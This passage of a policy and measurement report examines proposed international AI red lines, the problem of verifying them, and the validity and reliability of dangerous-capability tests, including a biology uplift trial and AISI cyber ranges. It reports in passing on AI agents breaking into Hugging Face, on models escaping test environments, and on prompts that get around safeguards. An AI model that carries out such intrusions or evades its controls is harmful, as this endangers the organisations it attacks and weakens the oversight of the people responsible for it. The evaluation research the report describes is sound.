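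Supporters of vague declarations can cite the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no targets for reducing the chemicals that damaged it. The convention gave them a forum to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which two years later set dates for reducing specific chemicals. But by then scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals. A substitute for a general-purpose AI model would be much harder to find.

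### Checking that others comply

The Dutch and French copies of the Paris Declaration list "verification" among the areas where governments want immediate results. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits the word, though this may just be an editing mistake. None of the versions explains how one signatory would check on another.

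Red lines are hard to verify because a developer has to show that its model stays within them, and other countries have to be able to believe it. The OECD essay proposes putting the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with nuclear power plants. It concedes that developers of current language models probably could not meet that burden, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough and attackers keep finding prompts that get around their safeguards.

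Ordinary testing cannot close this gap. If a model refuses all of 10,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than about three in 10,000 requests of the same kind. Over a billion such requests, that could still mean 300,000 failures. Attackers also do not choose their prompts at random, and once one attacker finds a prompt that works, others can copy it.

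According to the essay, a developer who cannot prove compliance should go back and design a safer system. Taken literally, this could rule out most of today's leading models. People who think the risk is catastrophic see that as a reason to change how companies build AI, but governments that want the benefits of current models are unlikely to sign such a rule.

The second problem is inspectors' access to AI models. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* propose an international body based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body's inspectors would need to examine models that governments regard as strategic assets. The White House reportedly tried to delay British testing of new American models, which shows that such access is sensitive even between allies.

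Inspectors might instead monitor the large data centres that companies use to train frontier models. These are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. But monitoring them would only reveal how much computing power a country has, because a data centre training a model for drug discovery looks much the same from outside as one training a model for cyberattacks.

### Lines that move

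When a model gets close to a red line, the people who set it have a reason to reconsider its wording. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and OpenAI announced plans to revise its framework while Astra was under review.

International proposals have also changed. The scientists in Beijing wanted no AI system to improve itself without human approval and help. The corresponding example in the Global Call applies only to systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation, and does not mention help. A system that designed its own successor, with humans only approving the plan, would break the Beijing rule. It would not break the later one, even if those humans did not fully understand the work. The campaigners may have had good reasons for narrowing the rule, since developers already use AI models in their research and a stricter rule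 might be impossible to apply.

A red line should sometimes move, because researchers may find that a capability is less dangerous than they thought or that defences have improved. An outside body could require developers to propose any changes long before a model reaches the line, and to publish their reasons. This would make it harder to move a line just because a finished model had crossed it.

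### Who may decide

When talks require unanimity, a few governments can block an agreement that most want. This happened at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026. According to Mother Jones, nearly 100 of more than 120 countries wanted to adopt binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The countries agreed only to work on a possible accord until 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

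Before the meeting, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Supporters of unanimity would reply that rules made without the main military powers would not bind those who have the weapons. Critics answer that a veto lets those same powers carry on during the talks, which have now lasted more than a decade.

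The same dispute arises over civilian AI. Trump described his agreement with Xi as guardrails for "the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An agreement between the two countries with the most advanced AI companies would cover much of the risk, but the rest of the world would have no say in it. Guterres prefers the UN, where every country has a voice. According to the Berliner Zeitung, he said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a debate on AI.

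Guterres proposes compatible national approaches rather than identical rules everywhere. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed after the Paris meeting that states could supervise models in different ways. This flexibility makes agreement easier when countries differ over methods, but it does not help when one country wants to ban a capability that another is selling.

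### The case against fixed lines

The American government's main objection is that restraint would be dangerous. Bessent describes Chinese AI models as the source of AI-based attacks, and sees American laboratories at the frontier as the best defence. If he is right, a red line on cyber capability that China ignored would leave the United States weaker. He has offered little public evidence that such attacks come only from Chinese models, and agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the argument applies as long as a rival might cheat, wherever today's attacks come from.

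At the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation (DW, 2025). A red line on capability can block useful work. If governments had banned models that can find unknown software flaws, OpenAI could not have used one to find serious flaws in Firefox.

Other critics doubt that the danger justifies such measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should focus on making society more resilient. They expect that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. Their advice works well against phishing and ordinary cybercrime, where defenders can learn from each attack. For an engineered pandemic, resilience would mean preparing vaccines,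 protective equipment and monitoring in advance, and many people could still die before these defences worked.

Critics also expect fixed lines to become obsolete, and American export rules from the 1990s support this view. The rules generally limited encryption software for foreign customers to 40-bit keys, short enough for American intelligence to break. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of university computers. The government largely lifted the limits in 2000, but a lot of software kept the weakened encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

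That line failed because it was a technical number only loosely connected to the harm. A rule such as "no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" will not go out of date when computers get faster. But testers need numbers, so even a lasting rule about harm requires a cut score that somebody keeps up to date.

### Possible routes to an agreement

The organisers of the Global Call would start with outcomes that every government rejects, which they call the lowest common denominator. An AI-assisted pandemic would probably qualify. Experts could then work backwards through the threat model to the capability that would make such a pandemic likely. This turns part of the dispute about values into a dispute about facts, but it depends on the estimates on which experts disagree widely. It also works better for deliberate attacks than for loss of control, which some governments do not yet accept as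 realistic.

A narrow agreement between two powers avoids many of these difficulties. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the rule does not depend on measuring what a model can do. The Shenzhen understanding could extend the idea to other weapons if the two governments define a major military action. For frontier models, they could begin by agreeing to warn each other when an AI system escapes from its test environment. Each side would learn whether the other keeps its promises, although such an agreement would not be a red line.

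Companies could also bring their thresholds closer together. Many already test for the same dangers, and the Global Call's organisers want them to harmonise their definitions. As an example, the organisers cite OpenAI's instruction to halt development of a model that reaches its Critical level. That halt is only temporary, so if every company copied the clause, they would share a threshold for adding protection. Companies might also settle on the weakest version that all of them could accept.

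The Paris signatories have chosen to start with technical standards. Countries can agree on how to measure a capability before they agree on how much of it to allow. At a score of 20, one government might require extra safeguards and another might ban the model, but both could use the same test. Countries could also compare results to see whether they disagree about what the model can do or only about how much risk to accept.

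The danger is that standards become a substitute for limits. CeSIA, the French safety organisation that co-organised the Global Call, complains that the Paris text lacks means of enforcement, and the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Macron has since suggested barring companies from selling their products in the signatories' markets unless they accept the declaration's principles. This could influence Google and Meta even if Washington never signs, but it would require laws that most of the signatories do not yet have.

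### How far the comparison with arms control holds

Campaigners for red lines often cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The first two were agreed during the Cold War, so intense rivalry does not make agreement impossible. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members have destroyed all the chemical agents they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Many dangerous chemicals, like AI, also have peaceful uses. The chemical treaty therefore bans all toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes such as industry and medicine. It also lists the most dangerous ones, which members must declare and inspectors can check. The general ban covers chemicals that have not yet been listed. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. AI negotiators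 could combine a broad ban on certain uses with a list of capabilities that developers must report, and update the list as models improve.

The IAEA has something like a cut score for plutonium. It treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The figure follows from physics, and inspectors can weigh plutonium and seal the container. An AI model's ability, however, depends on its tools, its prompts and the skill of the person using it, and can rise after the test. A thief can also copy the model's files and leave the originals in place.

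Limits on verification narrowed the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. They agreed on methods for explosions in the air, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the governments could not agree on inspections. The treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where states could check compliance, and left underground tests legal. If AI negotiators also limit red lines to what they can check, they may ban observable uses first and leave capabilities for later.

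The biological treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining it. But inspections don't guarantee compliance either. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but the declaration left out what the government chose to hide, and international investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

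Chemical weapons were also easier to give up because they are unpredictable on the battlefield and the major powers had other weapons. AI is useful to almost every army and company, which makes it more like nuclear technology. Under the nuclear treaty of 1968, most states agreed to go without nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful uses and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many non-nuclear states still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. The calls in Barbados for shared computing power suggest that poorer countries would want a similar bargain on AI.

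The Global Call also cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle-sized countries and campaigners achieved without the United States, Russia or China. It led many countries to destroy their landmines. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all early supporters of the Call for Control, have recently left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A coalition without the leading AI powers would face a further difficulty, because most of its members have no frontier models to give up. They can instead withhold access to their markets, data centres and public contracts.

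## Validity: whether a test measures the capability that matters

Even if governments agreed on a red line and a cut score, they would still need to know whether a model that scores below the cut score lacks the dangerous capability. This is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score.

A score can support some conclusions better than others. In the invented water-utility case, the model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises. If repeated runs give similar results, that is good evidence that it would solve roughly 30 per cent of similar exercises. It is weaker evidence that the model is a poor hacker, and very weak evidence that nobody could use it to break into a water utility.

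The American psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, so people who use a test have to justify both how they interpret the score and what they do with it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI. It examines whether a single safety score is valid for one particular use, helping a developer choose between models, rather than whether a safety test is valid in general.

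The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2004, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the liquid expand. It is less clear that "hacking ability" is a single attribute. If a model is good at finding flaws in websites but bad at moving through old industrial equipment, a score of 12 out of 40 is an average of several abilities.

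In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied Borsboom's definition to 81 models' results on HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts meant to get harmful help from a model. If one tendency to refuse caused all the answers, a single number for each model should predict which prompts it refuses. They hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them. The best method that used one number per model had a prediction error of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 when they gave each model three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests for copyrighted material. The overall HarmBench score therefore mixes several tendencies. HarmBench measures what models are willing to do, but testers could run the same analysis on a set of hacking exercises.

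In Messick's view, a mixed score can still be good enough for a release decision if it reliably separates models that would help an attacker from models that would not. Borsboom's definition helps explain why that may not last. Suppose that in older models all hacking skills improved together, so any hacking test predicted the rest. A developer then trains a new model heavily on capture-the-flag exercises. Its score rises but its skill with industrial equipment does not, so the score no longer predicts that skill.

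### Five kinds of evidence

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts how two American psychologists, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, explained in 1955 that validity needs close attention whenever people treat a test as a measure of a quality they cannot measure directly. It also describes a procedure from Hanna Wallach and colleagues, who want researchers to settle on a precise definition of what they are measuring before they build the test. "Can help with biological weapons" means different things to a virologist and a police officer. "Lets a person without laboratory experience produce a virus from its genetic sequence" is narrow enough to design a test around.

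Psychologists then look for several kinds of evidence. The names vary between authors, but five of them matter most for a dangerous-capability test:

| Kind of validity | Question about the test | Study that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the important parts of the capability? | Experts compare the tasks with the steps of the threat pathway and list the gaps |
| Convergent | Do other tests of the same capability rank models in a similar order? | Researchers run many models on both tests |
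| Discriminant | Does the score reflect more than some other quality, such as general knowledge? | Researchers run the same models on unrelated tests and check that the rankings agree less |
| Predictive | Do higher scores go with more success at the real task? | Researchers compare the scores of several models with the results of uplift trials, or with later incidents |
| External | Does the result hold for other users, tools and surroundings? | Testers repeat the test with realistic attackers, equipment and defences |

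Content validity depends on the threat model, because even well-designed exercises are of little use if they leave out the step that matters. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a weakness in the content validity of existing cyber tests, which concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion.

Testers have to consider convergent and discriminant validity together. Suppose two hacking tests rank 20 models in nearly the same order. This could be because both measure hacking ability, but if a mathematics test also ranks the models in that order, all three may simply reflect general ability. The hacking tests could still be useful, since general ability may be much of what an attacker needs, but they would not be good evidence that one model is unusually weak at hacking for its size.

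Predictive validity matters most for a release decision. It is also the hardest to establish, because researchers must compare the score with a result from outside the test. External validity can fail even when a score predicts well in one setting. For example, a score that predicts what company staff can do with a model may not predict what a criminal group can do with better tools and a year to practise.

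### What reviews of AI tests have found

Most large-scale evidence on validity concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. They used an AI model to help narrow 2,189 candidates to 522, and 29 experts then read these and kept 445.

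About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and 31 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting. These percentages involve some judgement, since a second expert who read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately well with the first.

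Many benchmark makers used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Exercises from hacking competitions may have a similar bias, because the organisers want people to be able to solve them in a weekend.

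*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks on subjects such as toxic language, bias and resistance to manipulation. Only 38 per cent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 68 per cent, the model answered single prompts with no follow-up. That would be a serious weakness in a test for biological or cyber misuse, where a person may work with the model for weeks and correct it along the way. Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indications of a trend, since they too coded the papers by hand.

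A scoring rule can go wrong even when the tasks are sensible. Wang and colleagues found an example in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and decides whether each one is safe. The official score, called F1, combines two fractions. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct:

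*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

On R-Judge, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a higher F1 score than five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so its precision is 0.527. Its F1 is therefore 0.69, while the five models scored between 0.30 and 0.57. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program only 0.5. Testers can check any test for this kind of flaw by scoring a program that has no ability.

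Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Among their first seven models, those that did well on one part of R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm, a benchmark of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, on a scale where −1 means opposite rankings and 0 means no relationship. With 18 models it was +0.02. Small samples are hard to avoid when studying convergent validity in dangerous-capability tests, because only a few models at any time are close to the thresholds.

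In the largest study of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as they did with other reasoning tests, so the two labels may not refer to different abilities. Tests of safety concepts such as bias often agreed only weakly with other tests that had the same label. The researchers point out that a concept like bias may have several parts, so weak agreement does not necessarily mean the tests are badly built.

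One well-known bias test seems to measure reasoning. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Across 53 models, accuracy on this test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

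Whether two benchmarks used the same format, such as multiple choice or written answers marked by another AI model, was a better predictor of how closely their rankings agreed than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks, four of them because formatting problems had distorted the results. The instructions for one of these four required a single-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a route in two steps, such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

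Bean and colleagues looked at language-model benchmarks of every kind, Yu and colleagues at safety benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues at the behaviour of agents, but none of them directly examined whether dangerous-capability tests are valid. Desai and colleagues included one test of dangerous knowledge, WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They grouped it with tests of flattery and other unwanted behaviour, so the group's average is weak evidence about WMDP itself.

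These faults are common enough that testers should check for them, but some dangerous-capability tests avoid the worst ones. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, success is clearly defined, and the model has to take many steps to reach it. But testers need evidence from outside the benchmark to tell whether a model that solves such exercises would also succeed against a real target.

### From biology questions to laboratory work

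In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology, many of them with pictures. The model answered about 44 per cent of the questions correctly, while virologists who could use the internet answered about 22 per cent of those in their own specialities correctly. People who worry about biological weapons reasonably asked whether a beginner with such a model could now do a virologist's work.

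The most direct way to test whether an AI model would help the actor in a threat model is an uplift trial with volunteers who resemble that actor. The trial must randomly assign volunteers to get either the AI model or only existing tools, because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or determined than those who do not. In most earlier public trials in biology, participants had to write plans or find information. The few laboratory trials were short or had at most ten participants.

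Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with all AI tools blocked, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

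The tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The three core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The researchers chose their main measure of success before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

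Only nine people completed the core sequence: four of those with language models (5.2 per cent) and five of those with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be chance. Among the separate tasks, growing cells showed the clearest sign of a benefit, with 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeding and 55.3 per cent of the others. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

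Because so few people had finished, the researchers afterwards combined the evidence from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit. The researchers put the chance of some benefit at about 85 per cent. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of the people with models than of those without.

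The logs and surveys help explain why the benefit was not larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn from video than from text. Between weeks two and eight, people who had the models came to find them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

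#### Why the trial does not settle what the questions measure

Models beat virologists on the biology questions but gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. The questions and the trial tested different things, so the trial result does not show that the questions are invalid. A high score on the questions is evidence that a model can answer a well-posed question from an expert. In the trial, a beginner had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge the model's answer and then carry it out by hand. A model that knows a great deal can still be of limited use to someone who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

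The trial also can't rule out that the questions predict uplift. To test that, researchers would need to give each of several groups a model with a different score and check whether people with higher-scoring models did better. All 77 people in this trial could use the same models, so there was no variation in scores to compare with the results.

The trial also had too few successes to detect anything but a large effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this trial had. Testers could also use easier tasks, or count progress through the intermediate steps, as Hong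 and colleagues did in their later analysis.

Another explanation may be that people used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could examine pictures. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Hong and colleagues suspect that good results take more skill in prompting than their four-hour training course provided.

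#### What the trial leaves open

The strongest reason to be cautious about the result is that the models were old. Participants began with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only in August, for the last weeks of the trial. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, developers had released newer models. Any uplift trial that takes months to run and analyse will have this problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since newer systems make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences and future users may be better at getting help from them.

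The participants also represent only one kind of attacker, so the trial cannot show whether the uplift would be larger or smaller for a trained biologist. It could be larger because a biologist would recognise more of the models' errors and ask better questions. It could be smaller because a biologist already knows more of what the models could tell them.

In other ways the conditions were easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to plan and complete the whole project alone. A beginner without that support would probably succeed less often, with or without AI. The uplift might still be higher than in the trial if models are good at the parts the trial left out, such as planning.

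The 2.8 that Anthropic used in 2025 as the limit of acceptable uplift can't be applied to this interval, even though the upper end, 2.62, is just below it. Anthropic compared scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared the chances of completing a practical task.

### From a simulated network to a defended one

In cybersecurity, testers can get closer to the real task by building a whole computer network, called a cyber range, and letting a model attack it. Shorter tests are also becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that two models had solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of the British institute's cyber test suites. A test is saturated when the best models all score so close together that it no longer separates them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found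 high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. A high score on a saturated hacking test is still good evidence that a model has the skills tested, but it cannot show how much more the model could do.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones that imitates an attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. On the way it explores the network, exploits flaws, steals passwords and moves from one machine to the next. AISI records how far each attempt gets, so a model that fails at the end still gets credit for the earlier steps.

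Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported 6 successes in 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the two Mythos results come from different versions of the model, so the second was not a repeat of the first.

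The range's content matches the threat well, since real intruders also have to link many steps, but its external validity is weaker. AISI described the simulated network as small and weakly defended, and had deliberately built a route through it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. A real intruder has to find a way in first, cannot be sure that a route exists, and may face staff who notice the attack and cut the connection. AISI concluded in May that its evidence did not show how the models would do against defended company systems.

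#### A harder range

Since then AISI has built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has three separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. The builders planted no route to the goal, which is to gain control of the research zone by recovering an administrator's password data.

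OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for the same model, which may come from a single fast run. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

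This answers part of the objection to The Last Ones, since the models found their own way through much stronger protection. The test still differed from an attack on a real company in other ways. Nobody was on duty to respond. AISI had switched off one of Windows' password protections because it did not work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

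A mistake in the router's settings also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they reached protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Real attackers exploit such mistakes too, so the success was genuine. But it is not evidence that the models could have got through the outer layer as AISI had designed it.

Some of these differences make the range easier than a real target, while others may make it harder. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A test on Zero Energy may therefore understate the danger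 to a hospital with old computers and two technicians. AISI calls its findings a floor, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows how little a low score may prove. In July, agents running on that model and on an unreleased research model had broken into Hugging Face. The two results are compatible, because at Hugging Face many agents worked together, the company's systems had different weaknesses, and the research model may have done some of the decisive work. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the failure on Zero Energy that GPT-5.6 Sol could not help to break into a real company.

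AISI could narrow the gap further by having human defenders protect the range without knowing when an attack was coming, and recording how often they stopped one. It also has not measured how much the models would help a human attacker, which would take an uplift trial like the one in biology. Volunteers could try to break into the range with and without a model, with beginners and professionals in separate groups.

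### Substitutes for testing the harm itself

Researchers cannot fully validate a dangerous-capability test, because that would mean letting the harm happen. They are not allowed to release a dangerous virus to find out whether a biology test predicted the harm, or to shut down a hospital to check a hacking score. Testers therefore have no direct evidence of predictive validity for the final steps of a threat pathway and have to rely on indirect evidence.

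Testing partial tasks is the substitute that takes the fewest resources. Testers divide the pathway into steps and test the ones they can make safe, as Hong and colleagues did with a harmless virus. But an attacker may take a route the chosen tasks do not cover, as Barnett and Thiergart object, and someone who can do every step separately may still fail to put them together. Testers can study the second problem by comparing short tests with longer ones. If models that score higher on single hacking exercises also get further through a cyber range, the exercises are a reasonable guide to longer attacks, at least for models like those tested. Researchers in biology could similarly compare question scores with results on single laboratory tasks, and those results with performance on a complete harmless project.

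Unlike model-only tests, uplift trials include the human user, but paid volunteers may lack a terrorist's motives and time. Researchers also face ethical limits on how closely a trial may resemble the real task, because every successful participant leaves with new skills. Hong and colleagues had a board of specialists in biosecurity and national security review the trial and decide whether it was safe to publish. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a seat on that board, though the funders had no authority over how the researchers ran the trial.

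Incident data come from real use, so they can reveal pathways and conditions that testers did not think of. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple way to combine such data with test scores. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in real conversations. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of requests about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of requests for sexual content. The second rate is about seven times the first. In a large collection of real conversations, however, self-harm came up in 0.05 per cent of queries and sexual content in 5.9 per cent. By the formula, the model would give an unwanted answer about self-harm once in about 90,000 queries and an unwanted sexual answer once in about 110, which is roughly 800 times as often. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow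 from its own numbers.)

The method suits common harms but works much less well for rare and deliberate ones, because a few requests from a capable attacker may matter more than millions from curious people. That attacker will also try to look like an ordinary user or run a model that nobody monitors.

Incident data are most promising in cybersecurity, where attacks are frequent. According to The Jakarta Post, AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. If investigators recorded which model the attackers used, which steps it performed and where it failed, testers could compare that record with the model's test scores. They would also need records of failed attacks, because successes alone would make every model look dangerous. Even then, the comparison would come only after the harm, and usually for a model that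 developers had already replaced. There are no such cases for engineered pandemics, so the evidence is limited to tests that use harmless viruses and volunteers.

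## Reliability: whether a test gives the same result again

A test of exactly the right skill is still of little use if the score depends on the day someone runs it. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it. Psychologists express it as a fraction. They split the spread of scores, measured as variance, into a part that comes from real differences between the test-takers and a part that comes from error:

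*reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)*

A model's true score is the average it would get if testers could repeat the test endlessly with fresh tasks of the same kind. A reliability of 1 means that all the differences in scores come from differences in true scores, and 0 means that none do.

Suppose a hacking test has a typical error of 7 percentage points, and the models' true scores typically lie 15 points from their average. Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that comes from true differences between models. Variance is the square of these typical distances, so the reliability is 225 / (225 + 49), or 0.82. If a developer then tests only the leading models, whose true scores typically lie 5 points from their average, the reliability drops to 25 / (25 + 49), or 0.34, even though the test's error is the same. A published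 reliability figure therefore applies only to models as varied as those the researchers tested. For a release decision, the size of the error near the cut score matters more than the reliability figure.

A reliable test can still be invalid. The program that always answers "unsafe" gets the same score on R-Judge every time, but it cannot tell a safe record from an unsafe one. The company in the water-utility case could run its 40 exercises a hundred times, get a score of 12 each time, and still know nothing about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

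An unreliable test cannot be very valid, because random error weakens the correlation between its scores and anything else. In the standard theory, the correlation between a score and any outside result cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. At a reliability of 0.34, the maximum correlation is 0.58, however well the testers chose the tasks.

### Five sources of error

Lee Cronbach, one of the two psychologists behind the 1955 account of validity, later worked out with colleagues how to trace error to separate sources. Five of them matter most for AI tests:

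| Source of error | Example | Study that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | One set happens to contain more website flaws, which the model is good at | Parallel task sets: testers build two sets to the same specification and run the same models on both |
| Random variation between runs | The model tries a different approach each time | Repeated runs: testers change nothing and run the test again |
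| Tools and prompts | The model can run its own code in one test but not in another | Controlled variation: testers change one setting at a time |
| Graders | One expert accepts a plan that another rejects | Agreement study: several graders mark the same answers separately |
| Laboratories | Two institutes build the same test differently | Joint testing: several laboratories test the same model |

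Reducing one kind of error leaves the others in place. If testers run the same 40 exercises a hundred times, they remove nearly all the random variation between runs, but the 40 exercises may still be unusually easy for that model.

The choice of tasks can affect a model's score more than anything else. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which several government institutes ran two openly released models on two sets of capture-the-flag hacking exercises. With the same settings, one model solved 67.5 per cent of the Intercode set and 10.5 per cent of Cybench. Cybench is much harder, so the two sets are not equivalent. But saying that a model solves two-thirds of hacking exercises means little unless the tester names the exercises.

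### How far chance can move a score

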